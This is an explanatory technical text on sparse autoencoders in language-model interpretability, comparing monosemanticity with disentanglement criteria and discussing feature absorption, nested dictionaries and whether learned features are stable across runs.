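Without the ReLU, the pentagon has a loss of 7.5, while ignoring three features gives a loss of only 3. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, which reduces the pentagon's loss to 0.95. A negative bias can remove the small positive overlaps too. The pentagon may be specific to this set-up. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), other training objectives and correlated data lead to different arrangements.

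### Reading five features from two numbers

A sparse autoencoder tries to reverse superposition. It rewrites each activation vector a as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

fi = ReLU(wi·a + bi), a ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Here fi is the activation of feature i, di is its direction in the dictionary, and training learns the weights wi and the biases. If the directions have length 1, the loss is

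‖a − â‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + …)

where â is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a parallel project.

For the pentagon, a suitable encoder has weights wi = 1.45·di and biases of −0.45. The table shows what it recovers when one or two features have the value 1.

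| Active features | Overlap of the activation with d1 to d5 | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

With only feature 1 active, the encoder recovers it exactly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also uses the example in which feature 1 and its neighbour are both active. The overlap then rises to 1.31, but the encoder still identifies the right pair. Features 1 and 3 together produce the vector 0.62·d2, the same vector that feature 2 produces alone at 62% of full strength, so no decoder can use the activation to distinguish these two cases.

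So the code is explicit only when inputs are sparse enough. If the five features are independent and each is absent 90% of the time, 80% of inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is absent 99% of the time, the share is 98%.

### The four criteria compared

| Disentanglement | Nearest requirement for dictionary features | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Monosemanticity | Judged by the inputs that activate a feature |
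| Compactness | None | Several features may share one concept |
| Explicitness | Faithful reconstruction | Applies to activations, not to factors |
| Independence | Sparsity | Limits how many features are active, not how they depend on each other |

Bricken and colleagues distinguish between specificity and sensitivity. A feature is specific if its concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitive if it is active when the concept is present. They consider specificity more important for ruling out polysemanticity. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active, and 98% when the feature is strongly active.

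A feature can be monosemantic and still have low sensitivity. The Arabic feature, for example, is inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead. Requiring every feature to have high sensitivity would be closer to requiring compactness, since a single feature would have to cover the whole concept. Bricken and colleagues don't require this, and larger dictionaries often divide a concept among more features.

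Explicitness changes more, because a dictionary only has to reconstruct the activations accurately, whatever information they contain. If the activations don't encode an object's colour, a dictionary can reconstruct them perfectly without representing colour, but a code that omits colour fails on explicitness if colour is one of the factors. Reconstruction is also imperfect in practice. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

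Sparsity can determine which axes to use, which independence cannot do when the factors are Gaussian. Suppose two features are rarely present together. If each has its own axis, one feature with the value 1 gives the code (1, 0), whose entries add up to 1. Rotating the axes by 45° changes the code to (0.71, 0.71), whose entries add up to 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower when each feature has its own axis.

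But the same penalty can favour a feature that combines two factors. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the", such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. Suppose the word and the subject each contribute a vector of length 1, and the two vectors are perpendicular. One feature for the word and one for the subject would reconstruct the sum perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "the in physics", pointing along the sum, would also reconstruct it perfectly, but with an activation of 1.41 and so a penalty of 1.41λ.

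This combined feature responds to one describable context, so it is monosemantic. But it depends on both word and subject, so it isn't modular if these are the factors. The combined features also can't be independent, because "the in physics" and "the in mathematics" are never active together. Bricken and colleagues accept that their penalty may be partly responsible for such features. They also think the network uses the combinations to some extent, because these allow sharper predictions than adding the effects of word and subject.

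A neuron can also be modular but polysemantic, depending on how the factors are listed. The neuron most similar in activity to the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. If language is a single factor with many values, this neuron may carry information about that factor alone, which would make it modular even though it responds to several languages. If "is Arabic", "is Korean" and so on count as separate factors, the neuron mixes them and is neither modular nor monosemantic.

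Such neurons can arise without superposition. Suppose one of four features, A to D, occurs each time, all equally often, and each predicts a different next word. Bricken and colleagues compare two uses of a single on–off neuron:

- If it is on for A only, the network predicts correctly after A and must otherwise guess among three words. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 nats.
- If it is on for A and B, the network always has to guess between two words. The average loss is ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

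The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it even though the layer stores no extra features. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They therefore gave up on designing monosemantic language models and turned to sparse autoencoders.

### The world or the network?

Disentanglement relates a representation to factors of the world, whereas monosemanticity relates a feature to the inputs that activate it. Usually nobody has a list of the correct features. Templeton and colleagues write that it isn't clear what the "ground truth" objective would be. Their training loss is only a proxy for interpretability, and they don't know how best to balance its two terms.

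Researchers can construct tests for some concepts. Bricken and colleagues could identify Arabic script by its characters and DNA sequences as long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. More abstract concepts have no such test, so Templeton and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a proposed description of a feature matched the text that activated it. The description is written after the feature is found, whereas a disentanglement benchmark starts from a list of factors.

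Interventions also differ. To test disentanglement, researchers set a factor in the world and observe the code. Bricken and colleagues instead changed a feature inside the network and observed the network's output. When they set the Arabic feature to 0, the network became worse at predicting Arabic text. This was evidence that the network uses the feature, and that the feature doesn't merely reflect a pattern in the data.

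Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. Counting any function of the input would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude useful ones that nobody has recognised yet. They tentatively defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this third definition is slightly circular. It also makes the true features depend on what networks learn, rather than on how the data arose.

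### What monosemanticity scores measure

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, write that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure monosemanticity. Existing scores use different criteria for what counts as one concept.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use labelled concepts and ask how distinct a neuron's activations are for each. By their standard, a neuron that is active for several concepts can still count as monosemantic if its activation strength differs clearly between them. For k concepts, the score is

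√(JSD / log₂ k)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the activation distributions. With all concepts weighted equally, as here, this divergence is the mutual information between concept and activation.

Suppose there are four concepts, and a neuron's activation is always 1 for the first, 2 for the second, 3 for the third and 4 for the fourth. The neuron identifies every concept and gets a perfect score of 1. A neuron with an activation of 3 for one concept and 1 for the others singles out one concept, but it carries only 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify all four, so its score is 0.64. (A special rule gives a score of 1 to neurons that are active for only one concept.) The score therefore rewards a neuron for revealing which concept is present, which is closer to explicitness than to modularity.

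Filus and Pokuciński's own score needs no labels. They represent each image by the set of dictionary features active for it. For every pair of images that activate the feature being scored, they divide the number of features the two images share by the number active for at least one of them. The feature's score is the average over all such pairs. Suppose a feature for wings is active in two images of birds, one with the features {wings, beak, feathers} and the other with {wings, beak, feathers, sky}. The images share three of four features, so the ratio for this pair is 0.75.

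A feature that responds to cats and cars might appear in the active sets {this feature, whiskers, fur} for a cat image and {this feature, wheels, headlights} for a car image. These sets share one of five features, so the score is 0.2. But a feature for red would also get 0.2 if its active sets were {red, wheels, headlights} and {red, fruit, leaf}. Red is a single concept that occurs in many contexts, the kind of factor a disentangled code should separate from its context. The score can penalise this separation because it measures how consistent a feature's contexts are.

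Filus and Pokuciński describe an earlier score that uses a separate network to judge how similar the images that activate a feature are. The score depends on which network is used. The average cosine similarity between images is 0.52 in CLIP, a network trained on images and text, and 0.07 in the vision network DINOv3, so CLIP tends to give higher scores. Another score measures how much the recognition of a labelled concept changes when researchers add or remove features, so it measures how useful a feature is for a classification task.

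### One goal or two?

The case for treating monosemanticity and disentanglement as a single goal starts with a larger network that Elhage and colleagues imagine in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call this network "disentangled" because each of its neurons represents one feature, and they suggest that real networks may be noisy, compressed versions of networks like it. A sparse autoencoder is then used to recover the disentangled code. In the pentagon with one feature active at full strength, this succeeds because each dictionary feature matches one original feature, which meets causal representation learning's standard of recovery up to order and scale.

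Templeton and colleagues likewise consider dictionary learning part of the broader literature on disentanglement. They point out, however, that work on disentanglement generally assumes at most as many factors as dimensions, while dictionary learning assumes more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, mostly studied 4,096 features from 512 neurons. But features outnumber dimensions only in the network's own layer, since the dictionary gives each feature its own dimension.

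If this account is right, it also explains why disentangling a layer directly is difficult. Elhage and colleagues suggest that many rare features, each unimportant alone, may matter a great deal together. Bricken and colleagues add that a layer with one feature per dimension would have to discard most of these features, and that this would typically harm the network's performance.

The case against assumes there is no single list of features to recover. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 features, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three, with one mainly active for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. All four features are monosemantic at some level of detail. Bricken and colleagues suspect that an ideal, larger set of features exists and that small dictionaries summarise it, but acknowledge that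 the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question.

Cyclic factors such as hue illustrate this difficulty. If a network stores hue as a point on a circle, a dictionary could have eight features, each active for one range of hues, or sixteen features with narrower ranges. Every feature in either dictionary would be monosemantic, and no finite number of features would be the correct one. Under the symmetry definition, hue remains a single factor however finely the circle is divided. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites evidence that some quantities in trained language models lie on curved surfaces, but leaves open how common they are.

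## Do monosemantic features separate known concepts?

Without an agreed list of features, nobody can check whether a dictionary is complete. But researchers can choose a few concepts, generate text in which they know the value of each one, and score the dictionary as they would any other representation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with four concepts.

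### Four concepts in artificial sentences

The concepts were voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A grammar generated 382,459 training sentences with known values for all four. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense and positive, and its domain is science. Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations.

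The experiment correlated two concepts by making positive sentences more common among the training sentences about science. The correlation in training varied from 0 to 1, but the concepts were always uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a dictionary that had merged "positive" with "scientific" would score worse.

One score for how well features match concepts is the average correlation between each concept value, such as "past tense", and the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with it. The results were far from perfect, and linear classifiers trained with labels did much better at correlations below 0.9. A second set of scores, which extends Eastwood and Williams's framework, helps explain why. Disentanglement (modularity), informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of dictionary, but completeness was low. Most features carried information about one concept,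 but each concept was spread over several features.

To find out how many features are needed to predict a concept value, Mueller and colleagues trained linear classifiers on limited numbers of features. For most dictionaries, accuracy levelled off at about ten features per concept value, but for standard ReLU dictionaries it was still rising between 10 and 50.

By these scores, the dictionaries are modular and explicit but not compact, which is compatible with monosemanticity.

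The separation is less clean in ordinary text. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active neurons in Gemma-2-2B for each of four parts of speech, and about 38% were common to all four lists. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, the share fell to about 18%, but many of the most active features were still not specific to one part of speech. Their separability score, which allows a feature to respond to several concepts at different strengths, rose from 0.41 to 0.62 on a set of texts with 14 topics.

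### What steering one concept does to the others

The scores so far measure what a feature reveals about the input. Steering tests what the feature does to the network's output. Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its maximum activation in the training data. Linear classifiers at the model's final layer then measured how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. (Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that value.)

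Steering effects can be separate in two ways. They are independent if changing one concept's feature leaves the other concepts unchanged. They are disjoint if two features don't interact, so that the effect of steering both at once equals the sum of the effects of steering each alone.

| Steered feature | Change for "science" | Change for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 4 | 1 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 3 |
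| Both | 4.5 | 4 |

These effects are disjoint because the last row is the sum of the other two. They are not independent, because the science feature also makes the text more positive.

Two scores measure independence. A feature's selectivity is its effect on its own concept value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of the other three concepts. A concept value's independence is the effect of its own feature divided by the sum of the effects of the other concepts' features on it. Higher is better for both scores, which have no upper limit for a perfectly separate feature. The table shows the averages.

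| Dictionary | Correlation in training | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

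Top-K dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the strongest features active, and sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between a model's activations on two sentences.

The four concepts have eleven values in total, so each sum in the selectivity score covers seven to nine effects. A feature that changed all eleven values equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The averages are higher, but a selectivity of 0.29 still means the side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect. If the side effects were all equal, each would be about 40% to 50% as large as the intended effect. Some features scored well above average, as high as 1.29.

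Disjointness, by contrast, was almost perfect. The sum of the separate effects explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the joint effects, even when the concepts had a correlation of 0.9 in training. Part of this result was probably unavoidable, because sparse shift autoencoders act on the final layer, where the classifiers also measure the effects. Both are linear, so the effects of two changes there must add up. The other dictionaries act on a middle layer, so later layers could have made the effects interact, but they hardly did.

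Effects can be additive even when a code mixes its factors completely, as in the rotated code for brightness and size. Disjointness is therefore similar to the symmetry definition's requirement that transformations commute, which is necessary for that definition but cannot show that the parts are separate.

The poor selectivity doesn't rule out that the features are modular, because steering leaves the input unchanged. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept are mostly not the ones that control it. When they instead chose the features with the greatest influence on the classifiers, the effects were larger but slightly less selective.

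Steering also does not test Suter and colleagues' causal definition, which concerns interventions on the factors themselves. If the network has learned that scientific prose is rarely negative, steering towards science should also change the sentiment, just as moving the pendulum moves its shadow. Some side effects may also come from setting features far above their normal range.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared dictionary features with the model's original neurons in 40 tests of suppressing a concept, and found that the results depended on the method. One method reduces an activation only to the extent that its strength indicates the unwanted concept, and it was more selective on dictionary features in 38 of the 40 tests. Setting the relevant features to 0 was more selective than doing the same to neurons in only 19, so dictionaries gave no clear advantage when researchers treated each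 feature as an on–off switch for one concept.

### Splitting and absorption

The division of one base64 feature into three narrower ones is an example of feature splitting, a relatively harmless form of low compactness. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a dictionary with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants a single feature for the letter can combine the two.

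Chanin and colleagues also identified a more troublesome form, which they named feature absorption. A general feature stays in the dictionary but is inactive in some cases that it should cover, because a more specific feature covers them instead. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature appeared to detect words that start with "s", but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for variants of the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the "starts with s" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that direction. When they removed this component from the "short" feature, the feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

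The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one concept implies another. Suppose that "starts with s" and "short" have perpendicular directions d1 and d2, each of length 1. The word "short" produces the activation d1 + d2, and any other word that starts with "s" produces d1. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
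|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general feature | d1 | d1 |
| Direction of the specific feature | d2 | d1 + d2 |
| Activations for "snake" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

To switch off the general feature on "short", the encoder gives it the weights d1 − d2. On "snake" its activation is then 1, but on "short" it is 1 − 1 = 0. Chanin and colleagues consider every degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1, with encoder weights d1 − δ·d2 for the general feature and the direction d2 + δ·d1 for the specific one. The reconstruction is always perfect, and the average sum of the activations is

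p11·(2 − δ) + p10

where p11 is the probability that both concepts are present and p10 the probability that only the general one is. The sum falls as δ increases, so the penalty favours complete absorption.

In one of their simulations, the general concept was present in 25% of the inputs and the specific one in 5%. The average sum of activations is then 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 with separate features and 0.25 with absorption. If the direction d1 + d2 must have length 1, as in the previous section, the specific feature needs an activation of 1.41 and the sum with absorption is 0.27, still below 0.30. A sparse autoencoder trained on these data learned the absorbed solution, though it recovered the true features when they were independent.

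The definitions disagree about the absorbed code. With the same frequencies, one can compare it to the code with separate features.

| Requirement | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active only when its concept is present | yes | yes |
| Total correlation (0 is best) | 0.11 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Explicit, with a linear decoder | yes | yes |
| Modular by which concepts can change a feature | yes | no |
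| Compact | yes | no |
| Recovery up to order and scale | yes | no |

The general feature is perfectly specific, because every word that activates it starts with "s". But it is active on only 80% of the words that start with "s", and someone who looks only at the examples that activate it would not notice the other 20%. The absorbed code is explicit, because the sum of the two activations still shows whether a word starts with "s". It isn't modular, because replacing "short" with "snake" turns the general feature on even though the first letter stays the same. The absorbed code even scores better on independence, as the XOR code did for the two correlated coins.

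What a feature detects can differ from what steering it changes. The specific feature detects only "short", but steering it adds both d1 and d2 to the activation. Absorption may therefore explain some side effects of steering, although Mueller and colleagues did not test this, and none of their four concepts implies another.

Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption even without a strict hierarchy, when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature had an activation of 1 when its concept occurred alone, but only 0.67 when both concepts were present.

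"A is for Absorption" measures absorption in language models by finding words whose first letter a linear classifier can identify from the activations, even though every main feature for that letter is inactive. A case counts only if a single other feature carries the letter's direction and has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. By this measure, which the paper describes as conservative, absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption.

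### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective to prevent absorption. It trains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. In one autoencoder, the smallest dictionary was the first 2,048 features, the next was the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries.

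Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the feature for "starts with s" but not the one for "short". If the general feature is active on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs d1 and misses d2, for a squared error of 1. If absorption has turned the general feature off, the small dictionary misses both directions and the error is 2. When the sparsity penalty is weak, absorption increases the error by more than it reduces the penalty.

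The table compares nested and standard dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, both with an average of 40 active features per token.

| Measure | Standard | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nested dictionaries are therefore more compact and closer to modular for concepts in a hierarchy, but their reconstructions are slightly less accurate. They also did better when Bussmann and colleagues removed the features for one class of text and checked whether classifiers for the other classes kept their accuracy. These results support the view that absorption comes from the dictionary's training objective rather than the network being interpreted. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not fully remove the problems.

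Bussmann and colleagues also call the nested features more disentangled because their directions overlap less. Measuring overlap can detect absorption, since d1 and d1 + d2 have a cosine similarity of 0.71, while d1 and d2 have a similarity of 0. But this adds another definition of "disentangled", having perpendicular directions, which doesn't guarantee that features have separate effects on the output. Mueller and colleagues warn that methods favouring perpendicular features may not recover independent mechanisms.

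Nesting also assumes that the general features are those that help most when only a few are available. This suits letters and words, but it gives no order for concepts such as tense and voice, because neither includes the other.

### Would another dictionary contain the same features?

Recovering the true features up to order and scale requires more than separating them. If there is one true list of features, different dictionaries should contain the same ones, apart from their order and scale.

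Monosemantic features do not separate known concepts in the same way across dictionaries of different sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether a dictionary can be a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the smaller one's performance, so the smaller list was incomplete. Other features could only replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues reported that only a third of the features were new when the dictionary doubled in size.

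Features in larger dictionaries can also be divisible. Leask trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that many were combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. Chanin and colleagues mention a feature for Einstein that splits into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get a feature at all.

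Even at a fixed size, the result depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one to maximise total cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature has a counterpart if both pairings match it with the same reference feature, and it counts as shared if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

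| Dictionary | Training tokens | Features with a counterpart | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK dictionaries limit the average number of active features instead of fixing the number for each token. With 50 million tokens, fewer than a third of their features were shared, although many dictionaries of this size reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction, the usual substitute for explicitness, is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found a particular set of features.

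Matched features may have little in common. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics and the reference feature to mathematical expressions and code. Even the stricter criterion, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is fairly loose because it allows angles of up to 46°. The axes of the rotated code for brightness and size would meet it, since they are only 45° from the original ones.

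The comparison may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched features had the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that training started from the same random values. They cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different starting values learned substantially different features.

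Other studies they cite offer a partial explanation. Lan and co-authors found that features span similar spaces even across language models. Gerasimov and co-authors found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in a few subspaces that do recur. Two dictionaries may therefore span the same plane with different axes. This would not count as recovery up to order and scale, but it could satisfy a definition that separates subspaces, such as the symmetry definition.

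Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, dictionaries trained on a fixed share of it converge to the same features as dictionaries trained on all of it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every optimal solution of the training objective contains the same features. More data doesn't make this assumption true, and the features could be wrong even if it holds. In the example with "short", the absorbed features have a lower loss than the separate ones, so every run could produce the absorbed features, which don't separate the two concepts.
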